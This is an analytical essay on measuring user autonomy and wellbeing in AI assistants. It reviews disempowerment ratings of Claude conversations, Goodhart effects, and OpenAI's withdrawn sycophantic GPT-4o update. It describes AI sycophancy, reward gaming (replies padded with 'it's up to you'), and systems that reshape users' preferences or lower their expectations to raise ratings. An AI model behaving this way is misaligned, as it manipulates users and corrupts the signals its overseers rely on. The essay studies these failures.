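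*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose a user tries two news sites. The first is useful on 80% of visits and the second on 60%, but she notices only half of the useful visits, so the sites seem useful 40% and 30% of the time. Someone with perfect perception, using sites that really were useful 40% and 30% of the time, would click in exactly the same pattern. In simulations, the best possible rule for using clicks to distinguish these two kinds of user was right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

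An observer can detect some biases by intervening. If the observer makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon leaves it, while one with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and stays. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. But the test can't detect the woman who overlooks half of her useful visits. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for them.

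A more encouraging result comes from a model of rational inattention, in which attention takes effort and people decide how much to learn before they choose. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows, for a simple version, that researchers can recover how much effort attention takes and some of people's preferences from their choices, even when people have false beliefs that the researchers don't know about. Other preferences are only partly recoverable unless the researchers know those beliefs. A method like this might distinguish people who choose something because they enjoy it from people who choose it because they are wrong about the future. But it assumes that people choose as well as they can given the effort attention takes, which rules out compulsion. *More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly traces irrational behaviour to imperfect memory,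 and relies on an assumed model of how memory fails.

Researchers can test some of these assumptions, for instance by measuring how much people remember. This makes the assumptions much better than none, and testing them narrows the range of goals that fit. But the tests don't show whether forgetting, impatience or guilt is part of the planner or part of the person's goals.

An observer also may not need a unique answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a competent AI system whose goal we can already measure but whose beliefs we can't see. We can't determine from its past behaviour exactly what it will do in new conditions, but we can sometimes rule out particular actions. A company might likewise settle for knowing that certain replies would be bad for Nadia on every plausible account of what she wants.

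### Value as a hidden variable

Social media companies face this problem when they rank posts by engagement, such as clicks and replies, because people also reply to posts that make them angry. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more hostile content about opposing groups than a chronological feed did. Users said this content made them feel worse.

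Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to infer value from behaviour without equating the two. They treat value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values a post and 0 if not. The metric is the probability that *V* = 1 given everything the user did. The designer estimates this probability by drawing a network that shows which behaviours depend on value and on one another, and by picking an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value is assumed to be known.

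On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses it on a post they value, so that P(*V* = 1 | pressed) = 0. The anchor must also meet three further conditions:

- Whatever else the user has done, value must affect how likely she is to press the button.
- Pressing it must not influence the other behaviours in the network.
- Once she has pressed it, the behaviours that led up to the press must tell us nothing more about whether she values the post.

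They also had to specify how common value is, so they set its overall probability at one half. To estimate one part of the model, they assumed that users valued half of the notifications an algorithm had chosen and none of those sent at random.

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notification data from millions of users. Their first network assumed that behaviours were unrelated once value was known, and it produced mostly negative probabilities. A second network implied that most behaviours, including clicking, were signs that the user did not value the post. This happened because people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. When the researchers added this link to the network, the results looked sensible. The estimated probability that a user valued a post was 65% after a click, 93% after a reply, 95% after marking it as a favourite,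 and 99% after lingering on it for more than 20 seconds.

The researchers knew that the first two networks were wrong because the results clashed with what they already believed about clicks and favourites, so those beliefs were their reference standard. They list other ways to check the metric, such as comparing it with surveys of what users value, but in this paper they tested only whether its parts fitted together as expected.

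#### What a biased anchor does

The figure for lingering may be unreliable, because Nadia lingers too. Suppose a platform shows 1,000 posts, and users linger on half of them. They value half of the posts they linger on and half of the rest, so lingering gives no information about value. The platform knows that users value half of all posts, and it uses "See less often" as its anchor.

If the anchor depends only on value, the share of posts in a group that users don't value is ½ × (the group's press rate ÷ the overall press rate). The table applies this formula to three ways people might use the button. In all three cases, the true share is 50%.

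| When people press the button | Presses, lingered posts | Presses, other posts | Inferred value, lingered posts | Inferred value, other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 10% of all posts they don't value | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| The same, but on only 2% of unvalued posts that held their attention | 5 | 25 | 83% | 17% |
| On 10% of unvalued posts, and also on 10% of valued posts that they lingered on | 50 | 25 | 33% | 67% |

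In the second row, the press rate is 1% for lingered posts and 3% overall, so the formula gives ½ × ⅓, or 17%, as the share that users don't value. People who can't look away from a post rarely ask to see fewer like it, and the metric counts the lack of a press as evidence that they value the post. The main assumption about the anchor still holds, because nobody presses the button on a post they value. The error arises because the network omits the effect of compulsion on pressing. In the third row, people value some upsetting posts, such as news of a war, but want a break from them.

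The bias also spreads to every other behaviour, because the platform interprets them all through the anchor. If people who linger also tend to reply, replies will look more valuable too.

An anchor that seems obvious can easily be biased. Milli and colleagues considered using favourites as a sign that users value a post, but found that people also favourite posts to save them for later or to end a conversation. A company with an AI assistant might choose the thumbs-up button as its anchor, but users may well approve of a reply that makes a decision for them.

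Still, the anchor model improves on weighting clicks and replies by guesswork. It replaces a dozen arbitrary weights with one main assumption that anyone can read and dispute, and that the platform can investigate by asking a few hundred people why they pressed the button. The model comes close to escaping the regress objection in the weak sense, though the network also contains assumptions, which are harder for an outsider to spot.

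### What people know about one another

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. If Nadia swears at her alarm and has twice deleted and reinstalled the app, none of her friends will conclude that she wants to be exhausted. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can make such inferences. Because their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer what people want.

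Language models may already have learned these assumptions from training on many descriptions of people wanting things, failing to get them and regretting what they did instead. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes one way to use this knowledge. A language model suggests preferences a person might have and estimates how likely each action would be given each preference. The method then updates the probability of each preference as the person acts. The tests involved inferring which restaurant someone preferred from where they walked and which places were open.

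Suppose a language model starts with three explanations for Nadia's use of the app: enjoyment (50%), compulsion (30%) and a mistake about tomorrow (20%). Without anyone having to write down a theory of compulsion, it estimates that someone would twice delete and reinstall the app with probability 5% if they enjoyed it, 60% if they used it compulsively and 20% if they were mistaken about tomorrow. Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 2.5%, 18% and 4%. Compulsion accounts for 18 of the total 24.5 points, so its probability rises from 30% to 73%.

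The theorem still applies here, because writing is behaviour too. The 60% estimate depends on treating deleting the app as an expression of what Nadia wants and reinstalling it as a lapse, when the reverse could be true. The system has to assume that people's written judgements about one another are mostly right. But this single assumption replaces thousands of separate rules about biases, anyone can state and examine it, and it seems much safer than assuming that people are rational.

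If inferring value from choices and ratings works, the system might not need a separate theory of autonomy. A model that can apply people's judgements to new situations should also have learned that people dislike being manipulated, and roughly what they count as manipulation.

The assumption is weakest where people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also affect what people say they value. What people write may be a skewed sample too, since people who regret an evening spent on their phones have more reason to write about it than people who enjoyed it.

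Nadia's case is fairly easy because most people would interpret the deleted app the same way. The contented servant and the Deferential Wife are harder cases. A language model trained on philosophers' debates about such people could summarize how opinions differ, which would be more useful to the company than a single score.

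## Scoring conversations for loss of autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have already scored real conversations in much the way the company proposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, they had a language model rate about 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. The team, mostly from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, wanted to know how often a conversation might distort what someone believes, values or does. Like Sturgeon and colleagues, they gave the model written criteria.

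### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic (they don't reflect her own values), or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her further in any of these directions.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her public comment, and send one that doesn't express her view.

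The word "situationally" means that the definition does not depend on what options a person has. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values can count as less disempowered than a millionaire who is deceived about his. The definition also excludes most lost skills, such as steering by the stars once everyone has satellite navigation. Deference is not disempowering in itself, since children sensibly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to hand over authority.

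Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "inauthentic". Sharma and colleagues understand values as lasting principles that guide a person's judgement across many situations, and they think each person has to discover her own. Scoring a conversation therefore requires finding out which values are the person's own, but not judging which values are good.

### Measuring the risk instead of the loss

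A transcript seldom shows whether a decision fits the person's values. If a nurse asks whether to take a teaching job and the assistant says yes, a reader can see that she asked for a decision and got one, but not whether teaching fits what she cares about.

Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about her own health. The potential for disempowerment is always there, but the doctor actually disempowers the patient only by acting against what the patient considers her best interest.

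The ratings cover three kinds of potential. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory. Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, and action distortion potential arises when she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values. The last two ratings therefore depend heavily on how much the user defers, although the definition doesn't count deference as a loss of autonomy.

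They also looked for signs of actual, or "actualised", disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or coming back to write "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted.

### What the ratings found

The conversations date from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on autonomy, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in these as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while handing over decisions in many areas of life counts as severe. When a rating was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

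The table combines figures from the paper with some from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 7,200 conversations | 0.048% of all conversations |
| Value judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 conversations | None detected |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 conversations | 0.018% of all conversations |

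Severe reality distortion potential is rare, but an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential was concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software. Users mostly invited it by asking questions such as "am I wrong?" or requesting complete messages to send to a partner.

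These figures imply that about one in ten conversations flagged for reality distortion also showed signs of actual distortion, as did about one in fifty of those flagged for action distortion. We can't compare these rates with those for conversations rated none or mild, because Opus didn't look for actual distortion there. Among the flagged conversations, these signs were more common when the user was vulnerable or treated Claude as an authority. That is some evidence that the ratings identify a real risk, but it doesn't establish that people whose conversations get higher ratings lose more autonomy.

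The method detected no changes in values, but this is not very reassuring, because it can detect a change only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who hadn't noticed their values shift would have no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't find any clear examples to test this part of their classifier on.

Regret is an imperfect sign of distorted action too. Suppose Claude drafts a love letter and the user sends it. She may say she should have trusted her own intuition if she is turned down, but never wonder whether the letter sounded like her if it works. Her regret depends on the reply as well as on whether the letter expressed her feelings.

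### What the human labels can confirm

Opus came within one severity level of a human rating 96.29% of the time. The test, described in an appendix, used 50 English-language conversations, chosen to include many severe ones. One person rated each conversation on the three kinds of potential and on four conditions that might make them worse, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Of the resulting 350 ratings, Opus matched 260 exactly (74.29%), was one level off on 77, and was further off on 13.

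Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. Someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every "none", "mild" and "moderate". If the human ratings were spread evenly across the four levels, that person would be within one level 75% of the time but match exactly only 25% of the time, so 74% exact agreement is better evidence that Opus was applying the criteria. An error of one level can still matter, because the line between mild and moderate decides whether a conversation counts as flagged.

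The sample is also too small to confirm rates as low as 0.076%, which is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false severe ratings. A random sample of 50 would contain none of these errors about 60% of the time. The screening step also misses cases. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. Sharma and colleagues warn that their results aren't precise estimates.

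With only one labeller, we can't tell how far a second person would have agreed. Individual raters in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues agreed only weakly. More labellers would help with this, but they still couldn't check authenticity, because they would read the same transcripts and know no more than Opus about what the users valued.

#### Stated values in place of authentic ones

The criteria deal with this gap by relying on what users say they value. If the assistant tells a user to take a job "because you said you value stability", this can count towards action distortion but not value judgement distortion. If the assistant tells her to take the job because the pay is higher, both apply, unless she has said that pay is her priority. An assistant that only agrees with a value judgement the user has already expressed doesn't distort her values.

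This rule is sensible for most conversations, but it fails in some of the cases that theories of autonomy were meant to handle. If the hypnotised devotee told the assistant that nothing matters more to her than the movement, and it agreed, the conversation would not meet the criteria for value distortion. The opposite error could occur with the deferring patient. If she asked three times what to do and got a recommendation each time, the conversation could be rated moderate for action distortion, however good her reasons for trusting the adviser.

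Some other lines are debatable. A student who submits a science paper written by the assistant gets no rating for action distortion, but a student who does the same in an ethics class gets a mild one, because the topic involves values. Someone who keeps asking which of two cars to buy gets a mild rating for value judgement distortion. But these judgements are published, so a critic can find the relevant line and propose a different one. In that respect, the study partly achieves the weak escape from the regress objection.

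Reality distortion is the easiest part to check, because evidence outside the conversation can help show whether a vaccine is dangerous or a neighbour is spying through the television. It is harder to check when the assistant says that a colleague is secretly in love with the user, but the colleague at least knows whether this is true. For value judgements, only the user is in a similar position to know, and the assistant may have influenced the user's judgement.

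### Why approval is a doubtful standard

Sharma and colleagues applied their criteria to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held within different topics, so it wasn't just that personal conversations are more popular than coding ones.

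If the company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as its labels, it might train its autonomy score to favour assistants that take decisions away from people. Approval is hard to trust partly because deceived people don't know they have been deceived. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average.

By contrast, approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually made inauthentic judgements or taken actions that didn't fit her values. This drop is partly a result of how the researchers chose the cases, so it doesn't by itself show that people disapprove once they see what has happened. The classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these conversations, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly.

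Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high approval "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". A tired father who asks for a ready-made email to his son's school may know what he is giving up and be glad to do so. In that case his thumbs up is accurate, and the classifier has flagged harmless help. We can't tell from approval alone whether users have overlooked a loss or the classifier has flagged one that isn't there, so we can conclude that the users are wrong only if we already trust the classifier.

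The people who rate conversations also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or Claude may have made fewer simple mistakes, so that complaints about them became a smaller part of the feedback.

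#### The test of preference models

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, also called a preference model, rather than directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model would discourage disempowering answers.

They had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering answer, such as a user asking what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. For each of these, they collected 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Opus classify them. They then checked which answers the preference model ranked highest as it chose from larger and larger sets.

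Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a preference model picks one from a set of four. If it always scored disempowering answers below the others, it would pick one only when all four were disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would pick one half the time, however large the set. Anthropic's ordinary preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was closer to the second case. Picking the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

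This is less worrying than the thumbs data, which suggested a preference for such answers. But it means the preference model gave little protection on prompts designed to need it. The classifier used in this test was also noisy, and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best", much as the company's imaginary score rewarded "it's up to you". This flaw matters more if developers then train an assistant against the score.

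### Scoring the assistant or asking the user

A metric can avoid guessing at users' values by scoring only the assistant, as Sturgeon and colleagues do in HumanAgencyBench, which uses 3,000 requests from simulated users. In the test for leaving important decisions to the user, the simulated user asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. In early trials the assistants always left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress.

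Every assistant receives the same requests, so a difference in scores must come from the assistants. Sharma and colleagues can't make that comparison as easily, because different assistants attract people who ask for different things. But a simulated user has no autonomy to lose, so a low score means that the assistant didn't do something the researchers consider supportive.

Sturgeon and colleagues openly assume that people shouldn't rely on current language models for a consequential decision after one brief exchange. That assumption may become less plausible as models improve. They also accept that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question.

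A survey can cover parts of a person's life that never appear in a transcript. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) found that users' wellbeing was generally more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to A News, 2,192 users answered questions in March about their satisfaction with life, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and 624 of them answered again in September.

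The survey's closest measure of autonomy was a score for "intentionality", meaning how deliberately people use AI and how far they feel in control of it. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that 86% called their use a deliberate choice, though 38% said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit. Among the four measures of wellbeing, self-knowledge was the most closely related to intentionality, with a correlation of 0.36 according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Statistically, intentionality accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge. But the same people rated themselves on both, so those who tend to rate themselves generously would score higher on both.

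Users who reported elsewhere in the study that they had lost a skill since they started using AI didn't rate their capabilities any lower, so the ratings missed this loss too. The researchers suspect that many of these users now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own ability. The standard behind the rating may have changed, as in Plant's example of Sam.

Average capability ratings fell between the two surveys, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline, but it had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Diario TI's *Anthropic* adds that the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and that people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out before September.

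### One nurse, three readings

These instruments could easily disagree about the same person. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant five times what she should do, and it recommends the teaching job each time. She then sends the resignation letter it drafts. Six months later, she says in a survey that she uses AI deliberately and knows herself well.

| Instrument | What it examines | Likely reading |
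|---|---|---|
| The criteria of Sharma and colleagues | The whole conversation | Moderate action distortion potential or worse |
| The criteria of Sturgeon and colleagues | The assistant's replies | Low score for leaving important decisions to the user |
| Anthropic's survey | What she says about herself | High intentionality and self-knowledge |

All three readings could be correct, because one concerns a risk, one the assistant's conduct, and one the nurse's opinion of herself. But the company wants to know whether the assistant reduced her autonomy, and at least three accounts fit the readings. She may have decided to resign months earlier and wanted encouragement. She may have been undecided until the assistant's confidence persuaded her. Or she may have been tired of deliberating and knowingly let the assistant decide for her.

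A record of her plans from before the conversation would help identify the first case. For nurses in general, the company could randomly vary whether the assistant gives a recommendation or only asks questions and sets out the facts. If most nurses have already decided, about the same share should resign in both groups. If 40% resign after a recommendation and 25% after only questions and facts, the recommendation is changing some people's decisions.

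Experiments can reveal effects that a survey misses. In Anthropic's survey, time spent with Claude showed almost no correlation with how people rated their relationships. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time socialising, and the reduction in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they started using AI again. The two studies covered different assistants and addressed different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But the lack of a correlation in the survey is only weak evidence that using AI has no effect on people's relationships.

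To separate nurses who were swayed into resigning from those who chose to hand over the decision, the company could ask them beforehand whether they wanted a recommendation or help thinking the decision through. It could also tell them afterwards how much the recommendation had influenced other nurses, and ask whether they still stood by how they had decided. Some would probably be alarmed, and others would say they had wanted advice and got it.

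The company would still have to decide what to conclude about the second group. On Walsh's view, they acted autonomously as long as they competently authorised the assistant to decide. Someone who thinks people should choose their own careers could accept every result of the experiment and still say these nurses had given up something important.

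## What happens when the metric is optimised

A score that tracks autonomy in last week's conversations may stop tracking it once the company optimises the assistant to raise the score. This weakening of the link between a proxy and the value it is meant to track is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy.

### Choosing the best of many

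Suppose the assistant drafts 16 replies to the nurse and sends the one with the highest score. Each score is the reply's true value plus an error unrelated to that value. Suppose value and error each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will then be about 25 points above average. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts for about half of that, so the chosen reply is really about 12.5 points better than average.

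Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula for normally distributed value and error. If value has variance *a*, error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, then about (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) of a large gain in the score is real. They prove this for the case where value varies more than error. When the variances are equal and the covariance is zero, the formula also gives one half.

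Now suppose a different score has errors that also average zero but are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are rare but not negligible. Three quarters of the errors lie between −10 and 0, but 1 in 100 is above 80 and 1 in 10,000 is above 980. (The chance of an error above *x* is 100/(*x* + 20)², for *x* ≥ −10.) The table shows how far the winning draft is above average under each score, with the heavy-tailed figures rounded.

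| Drafts | Gain in score, normal errors | Real gain | Gain in score, heavy-tailed errors | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 55 | 7 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 160 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 540 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 1,750 | 0.3 |

With 10,000 drafts and heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring draft is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its value is barely above average. In ordinary use, the score with heavy-tailed errors might have looked like the better of the two, because most of its errors are nearly the same and hardly affect how replies rank. The company would also see it rise much faster during optimisation.

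Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found the same contrast in training that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets true value keep rising. If they are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

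The outcome can be worse still if errors are largest where value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which optimising the metric drives the true value to its minimum. An autonomy metric that rewarded the phrase "it's up to you" would have roughly this sort of error if an assistant said it more often the harder it pushed users.

### Rare replies and deliberate gaming

In the example of the 16 drafts, the assistant wrote only replies it would have written anyway. Training can make rare replies common, which takes the score outside the range where the company tested it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives two ordinary replies 49% of the time each and a third reply 2% of the time. Across the three, the reward is positively correlated with true acceptability. But the rare reply gets the highest reward, mainly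 because of a spurious feature, so training shifts the model towards that reply. A test on ordinary conversations would contain few such replies and could easily miss the problem.

The damage also depends on which outputs the metric misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exactly computed example in which the metric overrates outputs that are rare and poor. Optimisation first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to about 0.40. With another metric, the output it overrates most is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

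Gaming is different because someone creates the errors on purpose. A manager whose bonus depended on the autonomy score might tell the assistant to end every reply with "it's up to you". A capable assistant might find the same trick by learning what raises the score.

### What the score leaves out

Even a metric without errors can fail if it covers only part of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a robot whose goal mentions only some of the attributes its designer cares about. Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

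- The designer always prefers more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable to the designer.
- The robot continues until it has raised its stated goal as far as possible.

Under these assumptions, if at least one attribute the metric omits can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes the designer's overall utility below any given level.

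In one of their examples, the designers of a website that ranks content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. The ranking system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, so it raises these equally and takes resources equally from the other two. The total first rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero.

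Designers who looked at the site halfway through would have been pleased. The danger comes from omitted attributes that compete with the score. The theorem doesn't show that every omission is harmful. If the autonomy score ignored honesty but honest replies happened to score best, training would improve honesty too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave unchanged any attributes the goal doesn't mention, though this requires some way of knowing what those attributes are. Or the designer could regularly update the goal to cover whatever currently matters most. They prove that regular updates work if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

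### How much optimisation can a metric bear?

Better data lets a developer optimise further, but the returns diminish quickly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the true gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the metric and *K* measures how far training may move the model's answers from the original ones. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm.

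Under this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Doubling the gain would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and found it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But a large reward model supplied the "true" values, as GPT-5 did for Landesberg and Narayan, so the same limit applies.

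Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed goal that rewards outcomes. To specify a safe goal, the designer would have to provide an impractical amount of information. Random behaviour is harmless under the same conditions. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to satisfy an arbitrary goal.

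They also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount can produce valuable results. Their argument concerns goals that reward outcomes, so it applies more directly to an assistant trained to raise users' autonomy, measured a year later, than to one trained to imitate how a good adviser behaves. The company may therefore have a reason to score the assistant's conduct even though it ultimately cares about outcomes.

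### Changing the people who set the standard

All these arguments depend on the true value staying fixed while the system optimises the proxy. With autonomy and wellbeing, the system can also change the people whose judgements serve as the reference standard.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates this at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two showings and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each showing will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

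Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him in this case. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one even after he had changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the metric regularly may not help, because by then Bob may sincerely ask for things to stay as they are.

#### Raising the rating by lowering expectations

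An invented example shows how this could happen with autonomy. Suppose the nurse's working life involves ten kinds of decision, such as which shifts she takes. Her reported autonomy is the number she makes herself, divided by the number she thinks she should make, times ten.

| What the assistant does | Decisions she makes | Decisions she thinks should be hers | Reported autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
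| Nothing yet | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Helps her negotiate more control | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Persuades her to expect less | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An assistant trained on a user's reports of her own autonomy would learn to persuade her to expect less, which leaves her with fewer decisions than before. If the company then collected new reports to check its autonomy score, she would say she felt fully autonomous, exactly as the score predicted.

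The company could detect the change by also counting the decisions she makes, or by asking her before and after to rate an imaginary nurse who makes six of the ten decisions. She would have given that nurse a 6 before and would give the maximum now. This shows that her standard has changed, but not whether the change is good. If she used to think she should decide when her colleagues took their holidays, expecting less may be an improvement. Someone still has to judge whether the assistant taught her something or persuaded her to settle for less.

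There is some evidence that chatbots can affect how people rate other parts of their lives. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) report in *Optimising for Flourishing* a trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) chatbots for three weeks. Those given the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with face-to-face interaction. They may have come to expect other people to be as agreeable as the chatbot, or their face-to-face conversations may really have got worse.

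Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each rule either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer that to inaction. This protects Bob, but in his case it rules out every action. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often manage to help one another acceptably without having settled in theory which preferences to serve.

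### A withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made it too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

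The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several changes made at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

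Automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good before the release, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. If people reward agreeable answers, both the training signal and the trial will favour a sycophantic model. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues later found that users gave above-average approval to potentially disempowering conversations. According to a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

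The testers' doubts were vague, but they were based on human judgement and pointed to a real problem. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good. It has also added sycophancy tests to its release process, which should catch the same fault next time but may miss others.

### Limits, floors and audits

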